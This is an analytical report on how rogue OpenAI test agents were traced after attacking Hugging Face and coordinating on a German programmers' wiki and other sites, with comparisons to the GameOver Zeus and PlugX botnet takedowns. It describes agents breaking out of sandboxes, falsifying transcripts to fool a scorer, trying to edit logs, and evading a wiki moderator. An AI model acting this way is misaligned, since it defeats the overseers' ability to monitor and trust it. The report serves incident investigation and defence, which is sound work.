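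The investigation also changed the account of the motive. In July both companies thought the agents wanted the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to produce the required answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Rid and Buchanan noted that motives are hard to establish, and the first explanation in this case needed correcting even though the investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

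A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and the researchers do not know why. OpenAI limited the researchers' review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation, so they did not check the account of how the two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents a week later. OpenAI also asked outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but its report does not state whether they checked that account.

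OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI removed some figures and some context about how the research model was trained and used. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased other passages. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important that the text does not mention.

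Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this arrangement. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers worried that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that the arrangement sets a good precedent. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

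Three people from outside the company read original transcripts and published the limits on what they could say. Readers still have to trust the researchers' judgement that the missing material was unimportant, but this is a clear improvement on Anthropic's attribution of the 2025 espionage campaign, which outsiders could not check.

OpenAI was also under pressure to publish more, and sooner. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI answered that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete, and did so on 26 August, the same day that Wijk and colleagues published.

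### Using AI to read the logs

A language model that Hugging Face already used to sort security alerts helped it detect the intrusion. There was too much material for people to read unaided, so the company had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the sequence, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

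Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, so no provider could block it and the stolen credentials didn't have to be sent to another company. Although open-weight models can make agents harder to trace, GLM-5.2 helped the investigators decipher most of the material that the agents had encrypted.

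Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with filters until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block cybersecurity work. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models, but only after the attack. Incident responders would do better to arrange such access beforehand. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns them not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

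Working quickly made the analysis less reliable. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, and their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The work was hard to check because both the transcripts and the analysis were difficult to follow.

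The AI also tended to describe events from the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description, and the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no specific sign that it had deliberately misled them, but they could not rule it out. They are less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident that people could examine by hand, but they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI.

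Investigators could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, as Hugging Face did. They would still need people to check the passages that an accusation depends on.

### Falsified transcripts

Agents trying to fool the scorer had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, so even a perfect reader of the transcript could be misled. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, and think the true share is somewhat higher because their search missed some cases. All the examples they found were small tests that were easy to spot.

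OpenAI's report appears more reassuring. The company says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may be compatible, because a log can accurately record a false result. Such a log would still mislead an investigator who wants to know what the machine did.

The damage was limited because setting up the deception left visible traces earlier in the transcript, and the agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning. Some wrote openly that a test of the method had worked. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not a human investigator. An agent that wanted to hide from people might well be more careful about what it wrote in its reasoning.

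Some agents also tried to remove messages or edit past logs, though the researchers saw none succeed. But by 19 July agents had gained control of systems that could have made deletion fairly easy, and OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

The best protection against falsified records was that different parties held different records. Falsifying a transcript at OpenAI would not change Hugging Face's logs, so investigators could compare the two. The same comparison would help with an agent on a rented server. If the agent controls the whole machine, the machine's logs are less trustworthy than the hosting provider's network records or the victim's logs, which the agent would have to reach separately.

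### If OpenAI had not looked

Even if OpenAI had never examined its own systems, Hugging Face would have had the hostname, the outside account and signs that somebody was testing agents. This evidence would probably have led investigators to OpenAI eventually, much as public traces led outsiders to link agents on a German wiki to the company. Police could also have asked Modal and the other services for connection records, which might well have pointed to OpenAI's network.

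This would have taken longer and ended with a question to OpenAI. If the police had asked on 17 July whether the company was responsible, its staff could honestly have said they knew of no connection. Investigators would then have needed either OpenAI's help in searching its records or enough evidence to compel a search. Meanwhile, the tests would have continued. Hugging Face had protected itself but could not stop agents on somebody else's machines from attacking another company.

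There was also a danger of accusing the wrong party. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. In its disclosure, Hugging Face wisely avoided guessing who the operator was, given how little it knew.

Schneier also asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that also got out of control. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. OpenAI does not mention any contribution by the police in its account of the identification.

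The agents would have been much harder to identify if they had run on servers rented under a false name. The hijacked machine and the borrowed accounts would still have led to bystanders, and Hugging Face might still have recovered thousands of commands. But the logs would not have contained an OpenAI hostname, and no security team would have called to ask for the stolen credentials to be replaced.

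## How outsiders linked agents on a German wiki to OpenAI

Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out who was behind the July intrusion by comparing their private records. About six weeks later, four outside researchers traced another group of OpenAI's agents from records anyone could read. The agents had left about 18,000 posts on public websites, most on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The researchers published their findings on 4 September 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

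### Finding the posts

DSEWiki is 25 years old and lets visitors edit its pages, but by 2026 it had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, according to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the researchers' own account on collusion.wiki. Agents first posted there successfully on 24 May 2026. They appear to have been working on timed research tasks, usually a series of five questions, and were supposed to read the web without writing to it. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The busiest week began on 16 June and produced about 13,000 edits, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026).

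A moderator noticed the posts as early as 2 June and began cleaning them up as spam. On 19 June an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". It is unclear whether the moderator realised that AI agents were responsible. Reuters could not reach the person who runs the site.

The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the Hugging Face attack, they began looking for other agents on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of website an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to. Its list included early wikis, and the researchers used a script to explore each category. They found DSEWiki in late August, two months after most of the activity had ended. No alert or complaint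 led them there, so they might easily have missed it with a worse list.

The moderator's deletions destroyed little of the evidence. DSEWiki keeps a history of all edits longer than 64 characters, which let the researchers rebuild most of the deleted pages. Other sites the agents used had different rules, and a few pages are permanently lost.

The researchers also published their data, with personal information removed, and Willison turned it into a searchable database within hours. The data leaves out ordinary human traffic, so anyone using it relies on the researchers' judgement about which posts came from agents. That judgement was probably easy for DSEWiki because the wiki had almost no human editors. The posts also came faster than a person could write them and focused on the sort of technical questions that AI companies use in tests.

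Published totals differ slightly. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported roughly 17,000. The researchers' figure of about 18,000 probably includes posts on related wikis.

### The evidence against OpenAI

The posts carried some 3,700 different self-given names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). About half, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a link with OpenAI, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. This was the easiest evidence to forge, because visitors to the wiki could call themselves anything. A model can also misidentify the company that made it, so a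 name may be wrong even without any intent to deceive. The names gave the researchers a reason to investigate OpenAI but could not establish that it was responsible.

The network addresses were better evidence than the names because they are harder to fake. A website sends its replies to the visitor's address, and the connection fails if they go to the wrong computer. The wiki's public logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts the share at 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits.

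Such a high share suggests that the posts had a common source, but the researchers couldn't tell from it which Azure customer that was. An impostor could also have rented a server there. In an ordinary trace, police would ask Microsoft for the customer's name, but the researchers had no power to do that.

The remaining couple of hundred edits came from other networks. According to collusion.wiki, these were two more cloud companies, Amazon and DigitalOcean, and Tor, a network that hides where its users are connecting from. The researchers attribute these edits to the same agents. An impostor could have added a few posts this way, but that would not explain the thousands from Azure. The researchers relied heavily on the agents' usual connection. If every post had come through Tor, they could have learned almost nothing from the addresses.

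The most telling evidence came from the wiki's visitor records. DSEWiki publishes the addresses of visitors as well as editors. The researchers found that visits from addresses related to OpenAI began on 21 June, four weeks after the first successful post. On 26 June, visits came from 33 of these addresses, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to individuals at OpenAI.

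An outsider would struggle to fake visits from a company's own network, but the visits show only that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki. They might have come because somebody else's agents were using the company's name. This is unlikely because no outsider had yet published anything about the posts, and dozens of OpenAI staff would probably not have found such an obscure site unless something inside the company had led them to it.

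The agents stopped editing on 22 June, the day after the first visits from OpenAI. They had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened. This is a reasonable inference, although a test may have reached its scheduled end that day. Agents made one more burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic, so any intervention did not keep every agent off the wiki.

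It is far more likely that the agents belonged to OpenAI than that an impostor staged the posts. An impostor could have faked the drop in activity more easily than the visits. The visitor log was public, so they could have waited for OpenAI's staff to appear and then stopped posting. But they would first have had to write thousands of posts about realistic test questions, for a month, on a site that almost nobody read. They would also have needed a way to draw OpenAI's attention to it without anyone else noticing.

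Reuters had separate support from two anonymous people familiar with the matter. Readers cannot check their accounts, but those accounts did not depend on the wiki's logs. The researchers wrote cautiously that the agents "appear to be" internal to OpenAI, which is the kind of graded language that Rid and Buchanan recommend. OpenAI's acknowledgement confirmed this conclusion.

### Searching for more sites

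Volunteers started looking for similar posts elsewhere as soon as the report came out. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, found more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters had reviewed the findings of six individuals and groups.

The volunteers had thousands of examples of the agents' writing, which Von Arx's group had lacked. Many searched for strings of text that appeared both on DSEWiki and on another site at around the same time. A long, odd string is good evidence of a connection because two unrelated people would rarely both write it. Usernames can also help, though a generic one such as "researcher" could belong to anybody.

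Others searched for the agents' research questions, which included one about the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. A student might well ask the same thing, so a matching question alone is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the same site also contains one of the odd strings or usernames.

Publishing the data made this kind of matching easier to fake. From 4 September, a hoaxer could copy a string from DSEWiki and plant it on another site. Posts dated between May and July are more reliable evidence, if investigators can trust the site's timestamps.

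The agents had used some obscure sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. The investigators also found posts on text-storage sites and traces in two universities' link shorteners.

Everyone that Reuters spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed sites, but the counts varied:

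| Who counted | Additional sites |
|---|---|
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide | At least 10 |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit | 18 |
| Von Arx's group, including finds by others that it considered credible | 23 |

Fortune (2026) reported 12 sites on the same day. Reuters could not verify every site, and Von Arx warned that all the estimates were incomplete. The counts may differ partly because people define a site differently. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, including DSEWiki. Counting those six as one site would lower a total by five.

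Finding the agents' text was easier than tying it to a company. In some cases investigators found IP addresses, which again pointed to Azure. But most websites do not publish visitor logs as DSEWiki does, and for many of the new sites the investigators had only text. A matching string could connect a post to the agents on DSEWiki, but connecting those agents to OpenAI still depended on the evidence from DSEWiki. If the researchers had been wrong about OpenAI, the volunteers would have repeated the mistake on every site they matched.

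The owners of the obscure sites listed above could have helped by checking their private logs, but none of them replied to Reuters. Small, neglected sites have few people to notice an agent's posts, and investigators may have trouble finding anyone to ask about them afterwards.

Byrd told Fortune that the searches also found signs of activity before and after the dates in the original report. The researchers still believed that the wiki agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because the wiki agents had permission to read the web and had not needed to break out to reach it.

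### What public records could show

Later investigations used records from other web services. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, examined urlquery.net, a security service that opens web links for its users and publishes reports on what happened. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents between November 2025 and September 2026. Transluce found evidence of agent activity dating back to at least 6 March 2026, two months before any incident others had reported.

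Cable and colleagues link "at least some" of the activity to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI, and they separate higher-confidence evidence from moderate-confidence evidence. The rest of the activity may come from agents run by OpenAI, another company or a private individual. The November scans are the most doubtful, since they are described only as potential attempts by agents to retrieve data.

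They also found three attempts to hack providers of public data. One, on 20 and 21 June, targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. An agent on DSEWiki had asked on 21 June for exact prescription figures from the same institute. Prescription statistics for Australian districts are an unusual enough interest that they can help connect the two sites, and the dates also matched.

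More organisations turned up in the following days. On 28 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* that the scans had taken place over three months. Meanwhile, nine people at the security company Asymmetric Security had spent 48 hours over a weekend searching public data alone.

Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents had probed a wide range of websites between March and September, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Some agents had also reached staging environments, where organisations test changes to their websites before publishing them. One of these belonged to the Australian institute.

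This may have been less serious than it sounds, because as far as the team knows, all the data that agents obtained from the staging environments was already public. The team also examined an attempt to make a US Department of Education database return more records than it should, and attempts to find exposed configuration files on a climate data site, but did not establish that any of these had worked. The public record contained good evidence of the attempts but little evidence of whether they had succeeded.

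Much of the evidence survived because third parties had copied it. Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, still held some of the agents' requests, and urlquery's published reports contained others. Neither service was set up to monitor AI agents. Their records depend on which services the agents happened to use, so the number that survive is a poor guide to how much activity there was or which organisations it affected most.

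Other records were erased or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues say they cannot rule out, from public information alone, that an agent accessed sensitive data. An agent might have tried to open a private file and failed, or opened it and left no public trace. More time would not have helped the team tell which had happened if the relevant record no longer existed or a company held it privately.

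The organisations could check what their servers had sent if they still had the logs, and OpenAI could search its transcripts for what its agents had received. Nine people could work out in a weekend which websites to ask about, but most of the missing answers could come only from the companies and agencies concerned.

### What OpenAI knew and disclosed

OpenAI's public statements came well after its staff had visited DSEWiki:

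| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21–26 June | Addresses related to OpenAI visit the wiki, and most of the agents' activity stops |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the Hugging Face attack without mentioning the wiki |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to questions from Congress, again without disclosing the wiki posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish, and OpenAI declines to confirm that the agents are its own |
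| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges that it did not disclose the "wiki incident" |
| 9 September | OpenAI says it is reviewing its agents' activity more broadly |

TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that the spokesperson who declined to confirm that the agents were OpenAI's also would not say when the company had learned of them. OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication. This was a fair reason not to discuss the details, but OpenAI staff had visited the wiki in June, so the company did not need the report to know about the posts.

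It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", while the wiki's logs suggest some staff knew more than two months before publication. Both may be true if the news took time to reach senior people.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls the silence a cover-up. He argues that a question from Congress clearly asked about such incidents and that OpenAI left this one out of its answer. Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to hide something when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. His doubt is reasonable, but the evidence had been public since May and outsiders did not find it until late August, so a company might well have hoped that they never would.

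A footnote in OpenAI's response to Congress acknowledged earlier "training and evaluation activities" in May, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office. The office complained that OpenAI still had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without authorisation. The footnote makes it harder to argue that OpenAI denied any earlier problem, but nobody could have used it to find the wiki.

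OpenAI disputes several other claims. Four people told Reuters that some investigators at the company wanted to look into the wider pattern of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Neither side has published documents that would settle the dispute.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that the company also objected to the word "hacking". Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, had used it to describe the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki's software. The disagreement is more about those attempts than about the posts, which Reuters later described as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam.

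OpenAI defended leaving the wiki out of its Hugging Face report by saying that the two incidents were unrelated. The researchers agree that different agents were probably involved. But the omission left outside reviewers with little chance of finding the earlier case. The period Wijk and colleagues could examine began on 26 June, four days after the main activity on the wiki ended.

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts. Only 17 days passed between the agents' sudden stop and the first recorded action against Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to disclose the posts quickly. Disclosure might have led outsiders to press for closer monitoring. But OpenAI's staff already knew about the wiki and allowed testing to continue after another alert on 27 June.

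The owners of the affected sites waited longest to hear from OpenAI. Leitner told Reuters that the company had not contacted him. He then received an unsigned email from OpenAI a few hours after the journalists presented their findings to the company, and said it fell "considerably short" of what he had expected. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, heard from OpenAI at about the same time. An earlier warning would have given the owners a better chance of saving their logs.

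Politicians took up the question of disclosure. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every website its agents had used to coordinate, and how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages. OpenAI appears from the logs to have noticed, but only after four weeks. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory requirements, as Fortune (2026) reported.

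On 5 September, OpenAI promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour an AI's developers did not intend. Four days later, it said its broader review had so far found nothing matching the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. It did not say how many sites its agents had used. The statement did not rule out many smaller incidents, and other people continued to report them.

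On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered and reported this. Wikimedia had its own servers to examine and the staff to do it, which the owners of a forgotten chemistry wiki or a personal website usually lack.

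## GameOver Zeus, PlugX and the record of botnet takedowns

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew they were its own. Since long before AI agents existed, police have dealt with software that nobody will switch off for them. Much of it runs in botnets, networks of infected machines whose owners rarely notice the infection. The machines get their commands from a common source, usually a command-and-control server.

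GameOver Zeus was a botnet whose operator the FBI named but could not arrest. A version of the PlugX worm kept spreading for years after its controllers had apparently abandoned it. The authorities took control of both networks, but many machines stayed infected.

### From a rented server to a name

Zeus was a malicious program that recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. In May 2009 the FBI began receiving complaints about fraudulent transfers from American business accounts. *Criminal Complaint* (Craig, 2014) gives the bureau's sworn account of the investigation.

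The following month iDefense, a security company, discovered that one version of Zeus was sending stolen passwords to a chat server. On 17 September the FBI traced the server's IP address to a hosting company in Brooklyn. The next day an employee there said the customer called himself "Alexey S." and claimed to represent a firm in Moscow. On 28 September the FBI searched the server under a warrant.

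The FBI had taken 11 days to get from an address to the machine's contents. The customer's name was little help, but the gang had set the server to log every chat message. The FBI searched the server three more times over the next eight months while the gang went on using it. In one conversation, members complained about a newspaper article describing one of their thefts.

The members used nicknames. The FBI connected one of the programmers, "lucky12345", to a real person through a series of other accounts:

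1. The FBI already had a copy of a criminal forum's server from another case. A forum user called Lastik gave lucky12345's chat address as his own and claimed to have written Zeus.
2. Dutch police seized a second chat server in about October 2010, after an American request for legal assistance. A user there called bashorg said that he was Lastik.
3. Bashorg usually connected through an address in Amsterdam, which may have been a relay. Several times, however, he connected from addresses in Krasnodar, a region of southern Russia. An account called odmin used the same addresses at about the same times.
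4. An American online service had an account in the name of Evgeniy Bogachev. In August 2010 someone logged in to it from five addresses that odmin also used, in one case within 13 minutes.

Records from two other companies added Bogachev's full name and a home address in Krasnodar.

Some of these links are weaker than Craig suggests. He describes the matching logins as extremely close in time, but a few were more than half a day apart, and one pair from 2011 was two days apart. Different people could also have used the same address if it belonged to a relay. Craig concedes that somebody else may have used one of Lastik's contact numbers in 2006 and 2007. But the same accounts matched repeatedly across several addresses and more than one service, and Lastik had volunteered some of the connections himself. Coincidence is a poor explanation for all this, although the case remains an accusation.

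If Bogachev was bashorg, he could have hidden his location by always using the relay. Rid and Buchanan emphasise mistakes like this one, which the FBI found only because the second chat server had kept its connection records.

The investigation was still slow. Prosecutors charged Bogachev under his nickname, lucky12345, in 2012 and named him in a complaint on 30 May 2014, five years after the first reports of fraud. Graff, a journalist who covered the case for *Wired*, notes that for most of that time the FBI did not know the name of the person it was chasing.

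### Taking over a network without a centre

The Nebraska complaint concerned an early version of Zeus. GameOver Zeus, which emerged around September 2011, was much harder to disrupt. It infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million.

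Police can disable an ordinary botnet by seizing its command-and-control server. In GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines passed messages to one another. Nautilus' *The $100 Million Bot Heist* explains that some of these machines relayed the operators' commands to the others and carried stolen data back. Most of the infected machines therefore never contacted the operators' servers directly, and seizing one machine revealed only its neighbours.

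As a fallback, the program also generated a list of 1,000 domain names each week, and every infected machine tried to contact them. Operators who lost their servers could regain control by registering just one name from the current list, so defenders had to block all 1,000 each week, or 52,000 a year.

The program calculated the random-looking names by a fixed rule. Researchers took the program apart, worked out the rule and produced the future lists. A court then ordered American domain registries to redirect the names they controlled to a substitute server. Russian companies controlled the names ending in .ru, so the order required American service providers to block connections to those names.

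A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive the traffic that infected machines try to send to their controller. This one would have done little good if the old channels had stayed open, so the investigators also cut off the relays between infected machines. Police seized command servers in several countries, including Canada, Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

British police had given the FBI a lead that tied the botnet to Bogachev: a server hosting a password-protected website that listed hundreds of fraudulent transfers. The FBI checked entries, including one for $198,234.03 from a company in Pennsylvania, and found that they matched victims' records. According to Nautilus, many of the IP addresses used to reach the site had also been used to access Bogachev's email account.

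The takeover did not depend on that identification. The US Department of Justice's *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* relied on two federal statutes that allow courts to stop continuing fraud and illegal interception of communications. The government filed the lawsuit under seal on 28 May 2014, as Courthouse News reports, so the defendants had no warning. Four of the five were known only by nicknames.

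Lawfare, a website on national security law, expressed doubts about the plan and pointed out that nobody was in a position to challenge it. Because the case moved quickly and in secret, the judge heard only from the government, and the owners of the infected computers did not know there was a case.

The operation was a technical success. In July, the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. Internet service providers and victims had reduced the number of infections by 31%. If the original estimate was right, between 345,000 and 690,000 computers were still infected, but the criminals could no longer command them.

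In eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, a researcher who had worked on the takedown warned that nothing prevented the operators from building a new botnet from scratch. A modified version without the peer-to-peer network appeared within weeks, but it had to infect new machines because the operators could no longer reach the old ones.

### Why no arrest followed

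Bogachev was in Anapa, a Russian resort on the Black Sea. Russian officials declined for years to arrest or extradite him, and Nautilus reports that some of them had used his network for espionage. The FBI offered $3 million in February 2015 for information leading to his arrest and conviction, according to Krebs on Security. The reward was unlikely to help much because the FBI already knew roughly where he lived.

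An earlier attempt at cooperation had also failed. American, British, Ukrainian and Russian police planned coordinated raids for 29 September 2010, and one of the three main targets was the man known as Slavik. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation* (2021) identifies him as Bogachev and describes how the operation went wrong that day.

Arresting him might not have ended the fraud. Fox-IT's *The Background of GameOver ZeuS* (2015) describes a group of more than 50 people, including technical support staff and people who recruited "money mules" to receive stolen money and pass it on.

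Naming a suspect can lead to an arrest years later if he travels. Craig's complaint also named Vyacheslav Penchukov, a Ukrainian who used the nickname "tank" in the Brooklyn chat logs. Swiss police arrested Penchukov in 2022, and he pleaded guilty in an American court in 2024, almost 15 years after the FBI first searched the server.

Investigators can also learn the real name behind an old nickname from another case. In 2014 Craig knew another member only as "aqua", a resident of Russia. The following year American prosecutors sued the alleged operators of Dridex, another banking botnet. The US Department of Justice's *United States’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* lists Maksim Yakubets among them, with "aqua" as his alias. A shared nickname would be weak evidence by itself, but investigators can use it to choose which old records to compare.

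### A worm that outlived its controllers

PlugX is a family of programs for controlling other people's computers, and hackers linked to the Chinese state have used it for many years. The version at issue was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. American authorities attribute this version to a group called Mustang Panda, which they say the Chinese government paid.

The worm spread through USB flash drives, without needing commands from a server. When someone opened an infected drive on a Windows computer, the worm copied itself to the computer, then to the next drive plugged in. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes outbreaks of one variant in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

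Infected machines tried to contact a command-and-control server at an IP address written into the program. By September 2023 that server was apparently gone. Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay, researchers at the French security company Sekoia, obtained the address for $7 and set up a sinkhole there. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that the sinkhole was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

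Whoever held that address could also send commands to the machines, because the worm's encryption was weak and it did not check that commands came from its original controllers. A criminal could have bought the address for $7, as Sekoia did, and acquired a working botnet. This is why Aimé and Meslay argue against treating an abandoned botnet as dead.

The various counts of infections and clean-ups measure different things:

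| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| IP addresses that contacted the sinkhole in its first six months | More than 2.5 million, in over 170 countries |
| IP addresses that contacted it on a typical day | 90,000 to 100,000 |
| US addresses that contacted the server between September 2023 and December 2024 | At least 45,000 |
| US computers and networks from which the FBI deleted the worm | About 4,258 |
| Addresses that received clean-up commands in the campaign led from France | 5,539 |

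The largest number greatly overstates the size of the botnet. A home connection may get a new address every few days, so one computer can be counted many times in six months. The daily figure is less inflated, but it misses computers that were off that day and counts ten infected machines behind one office address as one. Investigators counting copies of an agent by IP address would have the same problems.

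The Record reports that about 15 countries accounted for more than 80% of the infections on one day, with Nigeria, India and Iran at the top. Sekoia thought this pattern might mean the worm started in several countries, but was cautious because the worm had four years to spread. Even a nearly complete list of infected networks revealed little about what the worm's makers wanted.

### Deleting the worm by court order

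Sekoia could have removed the worm from many computers immediately, because the worm had a built-in command for deleting itself. The sinkhole could trigger the command by sending each computer the same single reply. But a private company would then have been changing other people's machines in more than 170 countries, so Sekoia offered the capability to police and national cybersecurity agencies instead.

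As a more thorough option, Aimé and Meslay wrote a small program that would clean an infected flash drive as well as the computer. The drive had to be plugged in at the time, and the program had to move the owner's files and delete data the worm had collected. They considered this very intrusive, and the campaign mostly used the simple command.

The Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie supervised the operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's logs, 22 showed interest in removing the worm, and ten removed it. Sekoia built a website where each country could choose which of its networks to clean. The sinkhole sent 59,475 clean-up commands, an average of almost 11 per address, possibly because several computers shared an address or because infected drives brought the worm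 back.

In the United States, the FBI needed a warrant because deleting the worm counted as searching a computer and seizing something on it. A federal magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only within one district. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the federal criminal procedure rules, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers that hackers have damaged if the computers are in at least five districts.

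The FBI worked through French police, who had access to the server. When an infected machine made contact, the server requested its IP address and, if the machine was in the United States, sent the delete command. The FBI had tested the command and told the court that it did not affect legitimate files or collect the computer's contents.

Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI could not use it to clean machines that stayed offline throughout. The FBI obtained nine warrants in a row, and the last expired on 3 January 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Internet service providers told owners about the clean-up only afterwards, because the FBI feared that earlier publicity would give the hackers time to change the malware.

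The 4,258 cleaned computers and networks amount to about 9% of the 45,000 American addresses, although the share of machines was probably higher because a machine's address can change. In December 2024 the FBI still believed that many American computers were infected. The operation could not reach infected flash drives or computers that never connect to the internet, as SecurityWeek also notes, so an old drive could restart an outbreak years later.

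The announcement reported no arrests, but that mattered less here than in the Bogachev case because an arrest would not have stopped the worm from copying itself. An agent still running after its operator was gone would pose a similar problem.

### How long takedowns last

US courts have often let prosecutors take over botnets without first identifying the operators. In 2011 the US Department of Justice sued 13 "John Doe" defendants over the Coreflood botnet and obtained a warrant for 29 domain names. The department's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2016) sought an order against the operators of Avalanche, a network that hosted malware, and referred to them by nicknames such as "flux" and "ffhost".

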